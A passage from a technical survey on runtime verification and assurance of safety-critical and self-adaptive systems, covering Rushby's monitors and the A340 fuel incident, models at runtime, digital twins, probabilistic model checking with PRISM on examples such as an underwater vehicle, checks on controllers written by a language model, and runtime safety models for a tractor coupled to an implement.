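A low-fuel warning comes late, and a monitor could warn earlier by checking the fuel transfers themselves. But "fuel is eventually pumped" is a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. A monitor can never detect a violation of it, because the pumps might still start later, however long they have been idle. Monitoring is effective only for safety properties, which state that something bad never happens.

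Rushby's solution was to add a deadline, which turns the liveness property into a safety property. His example was that the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour. The two properties can be compared as follows:

- Without a deadline: for every time t, there is a later time at which the pumps run.
- With a deadline: for every time t, there is a time between t and t + 1 hour at which the pumps run.

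Once an hour has passed without pumping, the second property is false whatever happens next, so a monitor can report the violation. Including a deadline is usually not much of a restriction, because most critical systems control something in real time and a late response is useless.

On the A340, a monitor with this rule would have raised an alarm by 20:34, nearly seven hours before engine 1 lost power. But the AAIB's figures also show that the rule needs refinement, because it could raise false alarms on flights with nothing wrong. Inner tank 1 fell from 17,200 kg at 19:41 to 14,000 kg at 21:14, about 2,000 kg an hour. A normal top-up of 1,000 kg therefore lasted roughly half an hour, and a full hour without one was a sign of trouble. However, the centre tank held only about 5,300 kg when the transfers stopped, less than an hour's supply for four engines. Once it was empty, a working system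 would have let the inner tanks drain to 4,000 kg before bringing fuel forward from the tail, and inner tank 1 took almost six hours to fall that far.

A better property would require a transfer to begin within, say, ten minutes whenever inner tank 1 is below 17,200 kg and the centre tank contains fuel. A monitor for this property would have raised an alarm at 19:51. The aircraft's designers had provided a warning for failed transfers from the centre tank, but it also depended on the master's outputs. Software can generate a monitor from either property, but only someone who knows how the fuel system works can tell which property is suitable.

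### How exact must a diagnosis be?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the fault may lie in a component other than the one it monitors. Rushby suggested finding the fault by model-based diagnosis, which starts from a model of the working system. Software replaces the models of individual components with faulty versions until the system model's behaviour matches what the monitors have observed. If several combinations of faults match, it normally selects the one with the fewest faults. The AAIB's investigators reasoned similarly. They considered it extremely improbable that all the pumps and valves had failed at once, but a failure of the master's outputs could explain why none of them responded.

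Much research on diagnosis aims to identify the exact fault, but there are often few possible responses. Faultfinder, an early NASA system for diagnosing jet engines, had only four: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher. If two faults call for the same response, there is no point in telling them apart. Rushby therefore proposed searching for the diagnosis and the response together, and making the diagnosis only as precise as the choice of response requires.

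On the A340, the crew had to transfer the fuel manually whichever part of the master had failed. But they needed to know whether there was a leak, because opening the valves between the engines can make a leaking aircraft run out of fuel sooner. The commander suspected a leak and sent a pilot to inspect the left wing and engines. Comparing the fuel loaded with the fuel burned and the fuel remaining would have shown that none was missing. Further diagnosis could then have waited until after the landing.

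When people have to carry out the response, Rushby wanted the model to include the information available to them. Manual transfer worked on the A340, but the arrows that normally show a transfer on the cockpit display relied on data from the master. The crew saw no arrows, concluded that the fuel was not moving and tried other procedures. A model that included the display might have predicted this confusion, and the instructions could then have directed the pilots to watch the tank quantities.

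### Runtime certification and related terms

Several terms in this field sound alike but refer to different things. The table compares them using the warehouse cart.

| Term | What happens during operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime verification | A monitor generated from a formal property checks the current run. | The monitor reports a load above 200 kg. |
| Runtime certification | Monitors check properties from the assurance case and supply evidence for certification. | The monitor's reports serve as evidence for A₁. |
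| Runtime assurance | A monitor switches control from an untrusted component to a trusted fallback. | A simple controller takes over and stops the overloaded cart. |
| Dynamic assurance case | Engineers or software revise the assurance case as new evidence arrives. | After several near misses, engineers lower their confidence in A₂. |

Usage varies, even in Rushby's work. In his 2008 talks, "runtime assurance" covered both monitoring and controller synthesis. *Safety Cases for Certification* (Rushby, 2008) described the modest approach as using runtime checks to keep an adaptive system within safe regions, which is close to the current meaning of runtime assurance.

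Runtime verification tools can build the monitors that runtime certification needs, and an alarm from one of these monitors can trigger the switch to a fallback. However, a monitor can work perfectly and still contribute nothing to certification. For example, if the cart's safety argument did not depend on its load, reports about the load would not support any of the argument's claims.

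## What is a model at runtime?

A monitor can report that a property no longer holds, but it rarely has enough information to determine what the system should do next. That requires a description of the system's current condition. Rushby wanted components to publish such descriptions but did not specify their contents. Software engineers were already studying them under the name "models@run.time", the title of a workshop series that began in 2006.

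In their survey *Models@run.time*, Bencomo, Götz and Song define a model at runtime as a causally connected self-representation of a system. The model emphasises the system's structure, behaviour or goals, and software or people can manipulate it for specific purposes during operation. "Self-representation" means that the model belongs to the system it describes. "Causally connected" means that a change in either the system or the model leads to a change in the other.

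### Origins in reflection and model-driven engineering

The causal connection comes from research on programming languages. Maes (1987), in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, gave the example of a program that steers a robot arm and holds data about the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the data change to match, and if the program changes the data, the arm moves to match. A reflective system is linked in the same way to data about itself, so it can answer questions about its own computation and alter it. Many programs already did a little of this, such as keeping statistics on their own performance, but programmers had to add each function by hand.

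The models come from model-driven engineering, in which developers describe software in abstract models and use tools to turn these into code. Traditionally, the models are not used once the system is running. In *On the Use of Software Models during Software Execution*, Bencomo argued that a system that nobody can shut down for changes needs a representation of itself while it runs. In one precursor, David Garlan and Bradley Schmerl translated events in a running system into a model of its architecture and compared this with the architecture its designers intended.

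In a chapter of *Models@run.time* (Bencomo, France and colleagues, 2014), Uwe Aßmann and co-authors explain why it is unpromising for a system to reason about its own code rather than a model of itself. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, so a system that analyses its own code may face questions it cannot settle. A model leaves out most of the detail, which can make the analysis manageable and some of the system's behaviour predictable. But the model must remain faithful to what the software does, and a system may need several models because each one discards information.

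### Following a failed pump through the model

Cheng and colleagues call the link from system to model descriptive and the link from model to system prescriptive. Suppose a chemical plant cools a reactor with pump P1 and keeps an identical pump, P2, in reserve. The reactor needs at least 50 litres of coolant a minute, and either pump can deliver 60. The control software keeps a model with an entry for every pump and valve.

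When P1 seizes, its flow meter drops to zero although its motor is switched on. In the descriptive direction, the software infers that P1 has failed and changes P1's entry in the model from "running" to "failed". An analysis of the model then shows that the reactor is receiving no coolant, and that starting P2 and opening its valve would restore the flow to 60 litres a minute. In the prescriptive direction, the software makes these two changes in the model, and another program translates them into commands to the real motor and valve.

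The model and the system need not update each other at the same speed. Bencomo described a design that updates the model as soon as the system changes, but applies changes in the model to the system only after the software has validated the new configuration. In the plant, this would give the software time to discover that opening P2's valve would take coolant from a second reactor. But delay can be a problem for a reactor that overheats within seconds. In Bencomo's work, the software generated commands by calculating the difference between the present and desired configurations, which took longer than running commands prepared in advance. The suggested remedy was to prepare the critical commands beforehand, as such a reactor would require.

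According to Maes, a causally connected system always has an accurate representation of its domain. This is true by definition, but engineers have to achieve it with sensors and actuators that can fail. If P2's motor has burnt out, P2 won't start on command, and a model that lists it as "running" only because the software sent the command is wrong. The model should therefore record commanded and measured states separately. A broken prescriptive link would resemble the fault in the A340's master fuel computer.

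*Mechanisms for Leveraging Models at Runtime in Self-Adaptive Software* (Bennaceur, France and colleagues, 2014) describes keeping the model and the system consistent as a challenge. Part of the difficulty is deciding when they may differ. They must differ briefly during every change, and a decision made in that interval may rest on outdated information. One proposal is to borrow transactions from databases, so that a group of changes takes effect either completely or not at all. If P2 started but its valve stayed shut, the software would stop P2. Bencomo, Götz and Song found only one paper that had addressed these questions, and the *Call for Papers* for MRT 2019, the fourteenth workshop in the series, still asked for work on them.

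### Borderline cases

A log of the plant's flow readings is not a model at runtime, because although it grows as the plant runs, editing it does not change the plant. RWTH Aachen's *Modeling of, for, and with Digital Twins* calls such a purposeful collection of data about a system a "digital shadow". A monitor that only compares the flow with 50 litres a minute does not qualify either, because it contains a requirement but no representation of the plant. A monitor that uses a model to predict its verdict, as in Bollig's example, normally does not qualify because its designers fixed the model beforehand and changing the model would not change the system. The log and either monitor could supply the data that keep a model at runtime up to date.

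Executable models are harder to classify. A computer runs such a model directly, so the model is the program. Early workshops included several papers on them, but the community came to insist on a causal connection between the model and the system, and Bencomo, Götz and Song admitted only 80 of the 95 workshop papers to their survey. They exclude an executable model if it is the system itself, because a causal connection requires two separate things.

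Maes had accepted a similar case. In most of the reflective languages she examined, a program's representation of itself is also what makes the program run, so the two always match. What matters seems to be whether the plant's controller can access its executable model. If it merely steps through the model, it has no self-representation in any useful sense, but if it can also inspect and rewrite the model while running, it is reflective in Maes's sense. She noted that a single representation has the drawback of needing to be both convenient to reason about and efficient to run. The match is also guaranteed only for the software, so a controller that executes its own model can still have a false record of whether P1 is pumping.

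### Digital twins and learned world models

A digital twin is software that represents a particular real system and uses that representation to provide services. Whether it counts as a model at runtime depends on how the term is defined, and D'Ambrogio, Hua and colleagues (2025) observe that the many definitions sometimes contradict one another. *A Survey of Modeling Languages for Automotive Digital Twins* (2026) requires that changes in either the twin or the original automatically carry over to the other, which amounts to a causal connection. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) does not require a twin to mirror the system's state in real time, so a twin in this sense may lack a causal connection.

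A twin's purpose is a better guide than its name to whether it has the prescriptive link. Haugen (2025), in *Digital Twins*, distinguishes twins for monitoring, simulation and control. In the plant, a monitoring twin would display P1's failure, and a simulation twin would show an operator what would happen if P2 started. Only a control twin would start P2 without waiting for a person, so only it clearly has the prescriptive link. Haugen expects some twins to progress from monitoring to control as people come to trust them, and notes that they must also become more accurate and reliable.

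A model at runtime belongs to a system in operation, but a twin can also exist without one. Michael, Cleophas and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Driven Engineering for Digital Twins*, point out that engineers may use a twin for simulations during design and abandon it before the real system operates. The original may also be a bridge or a forest, which has no software to hold a representation of itself.

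Recent work mostly treats models at runtime and digital twins as neighbouring ideas. *Towards Enriching Design-Time Models with Evidence from Simulation and Operational Activities* (2026) discusses them as separate lines of research. It describes work on models at runtime as often concentrating on adaptation, and work on twins as using operating data to keep models representative. Other work puts models used at runtime inside the twin. *A Model-Based Framework for Developing DTs in Industry 4.0* (2026) gives the example of a twin that detects anomalies by comparing a machine's behaviour with a model of how it should carry out its task, although this service needs only the descriptive direction. The research communities also overlap. Bencomo is a co-author of Michael and colleagues' paper, and EDTconf 2026's *Call for Papers* announced a conference on engineering digital twins alongside MODELS,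 the conference that hosted the models@run.time workshops.

A world model, often a trained neural network, predicts the result of an action in a given state. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) contrasts world models, which may learn patterns that hold across many assets, with digital twins, which typically represent one physical asset and stay synchronised with it. A network trained on data from hundreds of plants might accurately predict how fast a reactor heats up without coolant, but it is not a model at runtime if it has no record that P1 in this plant has stopped.

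A world model could become a model at runtime if engineers supplied it with live data from the plant and let a planner act on its predictions. Bencomo, Götz and Song accept indirect causal connections, in which software works out the effect on the system by complex reasoning. *Continuously Updating Digital Twins using Large Language Models* (2025) treats a digital twin as a special kind of world model that must keep updating along with its physical counterpart. Safety would remain difficult to check, because a world model may predict only a compact internal state, and engineers may be unable to find and check anything in that state that corresponds to P1.

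### What assurance researchers wanted

Cheng and colleagues, writing about assurance after the same 2011 seminar, saw three uses for models at runtime: to provide information about the running system, to change it, and to give software something to analyse in place of the implementation. Later methods of this kind recalculate the probability that a system meets its requirements, or represent safety certificates and safety cases as models.

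They also wanted designers to build assurance into the system from the start, with models of the objectives, the adaptation and the monitoring. In the plant, the objectives model would cover the minimum flow, the adaptation model would cover the condition of the pumps and any plan for changing it, and the monitoring model would cover the meters to be read. The links between the models matter because one change can affect all three. If a new process raised the minimum flow to 70 litres a minute, one pump would no longer be enough, and the software would have to plan for two and monitor both.

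Every stage of the adaptation loop would then include its own check. Before starting P2, the software would compare the plan with the safety requirements, and afterwards it would confirm that the plant was in a safe state. The adaptation process also needs requirements, such as one for settling time, the time from detecting a need for change to reaching the desired state. If the reactor would overheat in five minutes, a plan that takes ten minutes to restore the flow is too slow.

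In 2014, Cheng and colleagues reported that few existing models had been explicitly designed for assurance. Trapp and Schneider surveyed the same research from a safety engineering viewpoint and considered it a promising basis for assuring adaptive systems.

### The survey of 271 papers

Bencomo, Götz and Song examined how researchers had used such models. From 3,635 papers published up to the end of 2017, they selected 271 in which a model reflected a system's state and was causally connected to it. Self-adaptation was a purpose of 124 of these papers, assurance of 42 and fault tolerance of only eight, and a paper could have more than one purpose. The assurance category also covers properties such as performance and availability, so not all 42 papers are about safety.

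Only three of the 271 papers contributed to safety engineering as a research area. This figure may understate interest in safety, because the survey drew mainly on software engineering and adaptive systems venues, and none of the conferences it lists specialises in safety. A keyword search added only 19 papers. Even so, the low count suggests that people developing models at runtime seldom worked on safety problems.

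The applications also provided little evidence for anyone hoping to certify such a system. 126 papers had no case study. Among those that did, business software was the most common subject, with 23 papers, followed by cloud computing with 17. Robotics, healthcare and embedded systems had six each.

The choice of models is another limitation. Structural models, which describe a system's components and their condition, appeared in 136 papers, but models of physical processes appeared in only six. A structural model of the plant can show that P2 is connected to the reactor, but not how long the reactor can go without coolant, which determines whether switching to P2 is fast enough.

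Bencomo, Götz and Song called for more work on assurance and named autonomous vehicles as a compelling application. Developers typically left driving software's models of safety properties, surroundings and goals implicit in handwritten code. If these models were explicit, the vehicle could use them for checks during operation.

### The model must be assured too

A model at runtime adds components that the safety argument then depends on. In the plant, these include the flow meters, the software that interprets their readings, the model, the analysis, and the program that turns changes in the model into commands. If P1 fails while its flow meter is stuck at 60 litres a minute, the model will still show a healthy pump, and a correct analysis of the model will indicate that the reactor is safe. The model's accuracy is therefore an assumption in the sense of Rushby's theorems, and the software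 cannot justify that assumption by consulting the model.

Cheng and colleagues accepted that assurance based on such models can only be as good as the models, and listed how to measure their accuracy as an open research problem. For engineered systems, a common test is whether a simulation reproduces the real system's outputs closely enough when given the same inputs. Michael and colleagues report that this test is not considered sufficient for complex systems, such as biological and social ones, where people also need reasons to trust the model's internal structure. They compare the argument needed to establish that trust to a safety case. The plant's engineers would need at least to test the model against real pump failures and to provide a second measurement, such as the reactor's temperature, that could reveal a faulty flow meter.

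## How can a system re-verify itself after a change?

When one of a system's assumptions is false, its requirements may still hold, as they did for the overloaded cart in the empty aisle. To find out, the system has to repeat part of the analysis with the new facts. Quantitative verification at runtime does this for requirements about probabilities, rates and costs. The system keeps a model of its own behaviour with some values unspecified, fills them in from observation, and runs a tool that calculates whether each requirement still holds. If the current configuration fails, the tool can check alternatives.

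Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, describe the method with a formula much like Rushby's:

S, D ⊨ R

As before, S is the software's specification and R is its requirements. D is a set of assumptions about the software's surroundings. If observation shows that D has changed to D′, the software checks whether R still follows from S and D′. If it doesn't, the software looks for a new specification S′ such that R follows from S′ and D′. Runtime certification would only detect the false assumption, but here the system also replaces it with a current one and checks again whether R follows.

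### A Markov model with open parameters

The 2012 article's example is a medical service that analyses a patient's data and then changes the patient's drugs, raises an alarm or does nothing. The patient can also request an alarm directly. The model is a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each possible step from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state. For example, a successful analysis leads to an alarm with probability 0.12. Other probabilities are parameters with no fixed value, such as x, the probability that the alarm service fails, and y, the probability that the analysis service fails.

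Engineers write the requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, extended with probabilities and costs. One requirement limits the probability of an alarm failure after a call to the analysis service to at most 0.005. Another limits the expected cost of handling a request, which is the average cost over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. A probabilistic model checker calculates these probabilities and expected costs from the model. Most of the work described here uses the model checker PRISM.

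In this example the calculation is short. An alarm failure follows an analysis if the analysis succeeds, its result calls for an alarm, and the alarm then fails:

P₁ = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x

With x = 0.04 and y = 0.0015, P₁ is 0.0048 and the requirement holds. If x rises to 0.042, P₁ is 0.00503 and the requirement fails. The software could then switch to another provider's alarm service, provided the model shows that the new combination meets all the requirements.

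The model can also predict a violation. Alarms requested by patients also provide information about x. If these begin to fail more often, the updated model can show that the requirement no longer holds, even though no alarm has yet failed after an analysis. A monitor that observed only the analyses and the alarms that follow them would not detect the problem.

### Estimating the parameters

Because a small change in x can reverse the verdict, the estimates have to be good. The usual method is Bayesian learning, which starts from a prior estimate and moves towards the observed frequency as evidence accumulates. After k observations,

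estimate = c/(c + k) × prior + k/(c + k) × observed frequency

where c is the number of observations that the prior is worth. If the prior is 0.96 with c = 500, and the service then succeeds in 90 per cent of 500 calls, the estimate is 0.93. Digital twins in civil engineering can learn in a similar way. Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making*, update the probabilities of moving from one state to another as new data arrive.

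Bayesian learning needs a prior, but experts rarely know the probability of a single step inside a model. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, start instead from observations of the whole system. Their example is a fruit-picking robot that succeeded in 80 per cent of 200 missions and took 4.75 seconds on average. Before deployment, their software searches for step probabilities that would produce these figures. Engineers can then use those probabilities to estimate unrecorded quantities, such as the robot's energy use.

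Even with a good prior, the estimate can lag behind a sudden change. Suppose a service's success rate drops from 96 per cent to 87 per cent, and the system should react when the estimate falls below 95 per cent. If all observations count equally, the estimate reaches that threshold after one new observation for every eight old ones. With observations arriving at a constant rate, the system would react after seven and a half minutes if the service had been running for an hour, and after three hours if it had been running for a day. Until then, the model checker would approve configurations using a reliability that the service no longer had.

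Calinescu, Rafiq and colleagues (2014) simulated this situation in *Adaptive Model Learning for Continual Verification of Non-Functional Properties*. Plain Bayesian learning took 570 seconds to detect the first drop. Giving old observations less weight shortens this delay. Halving an observation's weight about every 70 seconds cut it to 6 seconds, but also produced 54 false alarms while the service was working normally. An adaptive method, which adjusts how fast observations lose weight based on how often they arrive, took 26 seconds and raised no false alarms.

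The adaptive method was slower to detect a recovery, taking 405 seconds. When observations arrived only twice a second, it took 128 seconds to detect the drop and 2,100 to detect the recovery. The designer can make it react faster, but only by accepting more false alarms, which can add expense even if nothing dangerous happens. In a trial with a simulated medical service, a slight fluctuation in one estimate made the system switch to a more expensive alarm service, perhaps unnecessarily.

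Forgetting old data does not help with events the system has never observed. As *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) points out, an estimate based only on counting gives such an event a probability of zero, although it may just be rare. For example, 300 calls without a failure are still compatible with a failure probability of 1 per cent. The paper therefore uses confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values, instead of single estimates. A cautious system can then accept a configuration only if it meets the requirement throughout the range.

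### An underwater vehicle loses a sensor

The most complete worked example comes from ENTRUST, a method for developing self-adaptive software together with its assurance case. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, apply it to an unmanned underwater vehicle that measures a property of the ocean, such as salinity. The vehicle has three sensors and can change its speed and switch each sensor on or off. It has four requirements:

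- R1: it takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled.
- R2: its sensors use at most 120 joules for every 10 metres.
- R3: among the configurations that meet R1 and R2, it uses the one with the lowest cost. In the example, the cost is the sensors' energy use over 10 metres, in joules, plus 200 divided by the speed in metres per second.
- R4: if it has not found such a configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, it reduces its speed to zero.

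R1 and R2 conflict because at a lower speed the vehicle takes more readings in every 10 metres but also uses more energy over that distance.

| Sensor | Readings per second | Energy per reading | Energy to switch on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.0 J | 10 J / 2 J |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 J | 8 J / 1.5 J |
| 3 | 4, falling to 1 | 2.1 J | 5 J / 1 J |

Each sensor has its own model, a continuous-time Markov chain in which steps occur at a given rate per second. After each reading, the model moves to an "accurate" state with a probability that depends on the vehicle's speed. The model counts accurate readings and adds up the energy used. PRISM combines the three models and calculates the expected totals over the time the vehicle takes to travel 10 metres.

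The vehicle starts at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on. It covers 10 metres in 3.57 seconds, and the two sensors take about 28.6 readings in that time. Then sensor 3 degrades from four readings a second to one. The two sensors now take at most 17.9 readings in 10 metres, so the vehicle would violate R1 even if every reading were accurate. Calinescu and colleagues calculate that only 13 of the readings would be accurate.

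The controller therefore has to find another configuration. It considers 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second for each of the seven ways to have at least one of the three sensors on, which makes 147 configurations. It discards those that violate R1 or R2 and compares the cost of the rest. The lowest-cost configuration uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. The controller switches sensor 1 on, then sensor 3 off, and then increases the speed.

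Simple arithmetic shows that this choice is plausible. Sensors 1 and 2 take nine readings a second, or about 28.1 in 10 metres, so R1 holds if at least 71 per cent of them are accurate. The readings use 77 joules, and switching both sensors on and sensor 3 off brings the total to about 96 joules, well below the limit.

The vehicle might also have met R1 by keeping sensors 2 and 3 and slowing to 1.8 metres per second. It would then have taken about 27.8 readings in 10 metres and used only 65 joules on them. But the slower speed would have raised the cost, excluding switching, from about 139 to 176. The controller selected the faster configuration because engineers gave speed a weight of 200, and it could have selected a different one under another weight.

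### Completing the assurance argument

The calculation also produces evidence for the vehicle's assurance case. The main claim is that the vehicle meets its requirements at all times. It is supported by the claims that the current configuration meets them and that the controller will find and switch to a suitable new one after a change. Each requirement has its own claim, with a place for the evidence.

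Engineers can supply the evidence for R4 before deployment. The places for evidence on R1 to R3 stay empty until the vehicle is running, because R1 to R3 depend on the rates at which the sensors are working. After sensor 3 degrades, the controller records the new configuration in the argument and fills those places with PRISM's results for sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. It also stores earlier versions of the argument, so an auditor can later see why the vehicle was using a particular configuration.

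Calinescu and colleagues present this updating of the evidence as an advance on runtime certification. Even so, the controller does not devise any new reasoning. Engineers wrote the structure of the argument, and much of its support comes from outside the running system:

| Part of the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| The current configuration meets R1 to R3 | PRISM's results during operation |
| The controller meets R4 and nine general requirements, such as never getting stuck | Model checking before deployment |
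| The software that executes the controller's model works correctly | Tests before deployment |
| The model checkers give correct results | Their record of use in many fields |
| The requirements are correct and cover the relevant failures | Assumed, and left to other assurance work |
| The vehicle carries out the controller's commands | Assumed, and left to other assurance work |
| The sensor models are accurate | Left to suitable methods for building and updating them |

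The evidence for R4 shows how these parts depend on one another. Engineers used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, to verify that the controller always plans a speed of zero if the analysis takes longer than two seconds. The proof covers only the controller's plan, and whether the vehicle then stops depends on its motors and the software that drives them. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle could also travel 10 metres in those two seconds without adequate measurements before it began to stop.

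### What the experiments tested

The researchers ran ENTRUST on two simulated systems. In 2,100 seconds of simulated time, the underwater vehicle's sensors failed and recovered several times. When sensors 2 and 3 both degraded, for instance, the controller used sensor 1 alone and slowed the vehicle to 2.1 metres per second. It also periodically switched the degraded sensors on briefly to check whether they had recovered. If the vehicle had kept its original configuration, it would have taken only 13, 15 and 7 accurate measurements per 10 metres in the three periods with faults, instead of the required 20.

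The other system was a prototype based on the software of a European foreign exchange broker. It used six online services, each available from two providers, which gave 64 configurations. A transaction had to succeed with probability at least 0.9, and its services had to respond within five seconds in total. If the controller could not find a suitable configuration within two seconds, the system skipped the step that places an order, so that it never traded on stale data.

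To test whether the results depended on the chosen numbers, the researchers simulated vehicles with three to six sensors. They ran 30 trials for each number of sensors, with random values for the sensors' energy use and the weights in the cost formula. The controller found and used a suitable configuration whenever one existed. Otherwise, it stopped the vehicle until a sensor recovered.

The checks were fast enough for systems of this size. On a laptop, PRISM took less than 10 milliseconds to check each configuration of the three-sensor vehicle and less than 1.5 seconds to check all of them. For the trading system, it took less than 30 milliseconds per configuration and less than two seconds in total, which leaves little margin before that system's deadline. Model checking before deployment took up to 12 minutes per property, but it had no deadline.

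Analysis time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or services. With 21 speeds, a six-sensor vehicle has 1,323 configurations, and checking them all would take about 13 seconds even if each still took only 10 milliseconds. Calinescu and colleagues put the practical limit at hundreds of configurations. If the analysis takes too long, R4 still applies, so the vehicle would stop more often than necessary. If the vehicle can stop safely, slow analysis delays the mission without endangering the vehicle.

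The experiments used simulated sensors, with no real vehicle or ocean. The researchers confirmed that the sensors had reported each change accurately, so the trials did not show what happens when an estimate is late or wrong. The models already represented the kinds of fault used, such as a lower sensor rate or a slower service. A failure that added a new kind of behaviour would have been a harder test. Only the researchers' own groups did the evaluation, and they acknowledged that they still lacked the industrial evidence needed before approaching a regulator.

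### Doing most of the calculation beforehand

Doing the difficult part of the calculation before deployment can save time. In the medical example, a tool can derive the formula for P₁ once, and the running system then only has to insert the latest values of x and y. According to the 2012 article by Calinescu and colleagues, inserting them takes negligible time whatever the size of the system.

*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to a robot that helps a person put on a jacket. The main hazard is that the jacket snags. The paper's Markov model has ten stages, including an undetected snag, a request for the person's help and an abandoned task. The robot updates the probabilities from its force sensors and from what the person tells it, giving more weight to recent observations. It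 then evaluates formulas prepared in advance, for example to check that the probability of abandoning the task is below 10 per cent. If the risk becomes too high, the robot slows down, reduces its force or stops.

The tools could not produce a formula for every requirement. For example, the researchers had to use simulation to check whether the robot would finish within the planned time in at least 95 per cent of cases. They tested the robot's basic responses to snags and complaints of discomfort in physical trials, and evaluated the probabilistic checks with the formulas and in simulation. Each formula also applies only to the model structure it was derived from. If the robot gained a new way to free a snagged sleeve, engineers would have to extend the model and derive the formulas again.

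Other methods reuse earlier results. When a change affects only a small part of a model, a tool can re-verify that part and keep the results for the rest. In one implementation described in the 2012 article, this reduced the time by a factor of up to 100. A system can also use idle time to check configurations it is likely to need soon. On a variant of the underwater vehicle, storing past results and looking ahead often made the selection more than ten times faster. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the field, describes methods that verify a whole family of configurations together instead of one by one.

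### Simulating instead of calculating

Statistical model checking reduces the work by estimating the answer instead of computing it exactly. The tool simulates many random runs of the model and counts how often the property holds. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes up to about 9,600 runs, and for a margin of five points about 385 are enough. The number of runs does not depend on how many states the model has, so the method can handle models that are too large to analyse exhaustively.

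In *ActivFORMS*, Weyns and Iftikhar (2019) were the first to use statistical model checking in operation to choose between configurations. Their evaluation included a deployed sensor network that monitors building security in Leuven, Belgium, whereas ENTRUST's included no deployed system. They excluded real-time systems and assumed that the surroundings change much more slowly than the system can adapt. *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical and Statistical Model Checking* (2025) proposed combining exhaustive and statistical checks for digital twins, whose many connected models may behave inconsistently while they run.

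Simulation works reasonably well for estimating how many messages a network loses, but it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. If a failure occurs on average in one run in a million, 9,600 runs have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one. The limit for an airliner, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, is far lower than plain simulation could confirm in the seconds available after a change.

### Checking controllers written by a language model

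In all these examples, engineers defined the possible configurations beforehand. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) instead let a large language model write the controllers. In one test problem, a simulated robot must visit three places on a map in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. The language model writes a short list of rules, such as preferring moves that bring the robot closer to its goal without risking a slip into the obstacle's path.

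Before each run, the system builds a Markov model of the new map, and PRISM calculates the worst result that the rules allow. If the current rules meet every requirement, the system keeps them. If not, it checks the other rule lists in its library and, if none passes, prompts the language model for a new one. In one example, a rule list had a worst-case probability of 0.793 of reaching the second place before the third, just below the required 0.8, so the system rejected it. The replacement's probability was 0.822. Nobody has to trust the language model to write correct rules, because the system uses only rules that have passed the check.

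Checking a stored rule list took a median of 2.7 seconds. Calculating a new controller for a particular map took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored one, and having the language model write a new list took a median of 808 seconds. Reuse therefore makes the method practical. Rule lists written by the model Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on about 90 per cent of the maps kept back for testing, most of them larger than any map used to write the rules. In sequences of runs that the researchers chose by hand, existing lists were enough about 85 per cent of the time.

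The method did worse on the video game Pac-Man, where the requirement was to keep the probability of being caught at or below 0.56. No rule list passed for games longer than 20 steps. In a series of 36 games, the system postponed 13 because it had no verified controller. It could have calculated a separate controller for each of these games, but the researchers had switched that option off to see where the language model failed.

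The requirements in these tests were also lenient. A controller could pass even if the robot had a 30 per cent chance of hitting the obstacle on each part of its route. PRISM can check a much stricter limit in the same way, but the estimates in the model would have to be much more accurate. An error of one percentage point in the probability of a slip hardly matters with a limit of 30 per cent, but could change the result if the limit were one in a million.

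## How much of the safety engineer's work can be handed to the system?

A system such as ENTRUST's underwater vehicle can recalculate its own evidence, but engineers wrote its requirements and most of its safety argument. Trapp and Schneider asked how much more of the engineers' work a running system could take over. Engineers normally begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment to identify what could cause harm and how serious the risk is. They turn the results into safety goals, design measures to achieve them, and verify and test those measures. They then compile the safety case before the system is certified.

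Trapp and Schneider moved these steps to runtime in reverse order, starting with the certificate, and so defined four levels. Each level adds one safety model at runtime, meaning a certificate, safety case, test suite or hazard analysis in a form the running system can evaluate. The levels build on one another, so a system that revises its hazard analysis must also be able to revise the tests and arguments that follow from it.

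| What the system holds | What it decides | What people still decide | Change it can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate: its guarantees, and what it demands of other systems in return | Which guarantees hold with its present partners | Every variant of the certificate, and the argument and evidence behind it | Situations that engineers anticipated |
| Safety case: the full argument and its evidence | Which evidence is still valid, and whether the argument still holds | The requirements and the checks that produce evidence | A new structure or behaviour, if requirements and interfaces stay the same |
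| Verification and validation models: test cases and pass criteria | Which new checks a change calls for, and where a fault lies | The hazards and safety goals | A more extensive redesign under the same safety goals |
| Hazard and risk analysis | Which hazards exist, how serious they are and which safety goals follow | How the software performs the analysis, and how much risk is tolerable | New requirements |

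### A tractor and an unfamiliar implement

Suppose a farmer couples a tractor to an implement that was released after the tractor and can command it to accelerate. At the certificate level, the tractor might guarantee safe acceleration on condition that the implement's commands are accurate. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) gives the example that a command may differ from the intended acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s². The condition also has an integrity level, which indicates how rigorously the implement's manufacturer must have ensured it. The tractor compares its demands with the implement's guarantees and hands over control only if they match. Its software needs no information about how the other manufacturer met the guarantee.

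Matching certificates may not be enough, because two machines that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. If the tractor and the implement share a communication link, for example, the software must also check that the link has enough capacity for both.

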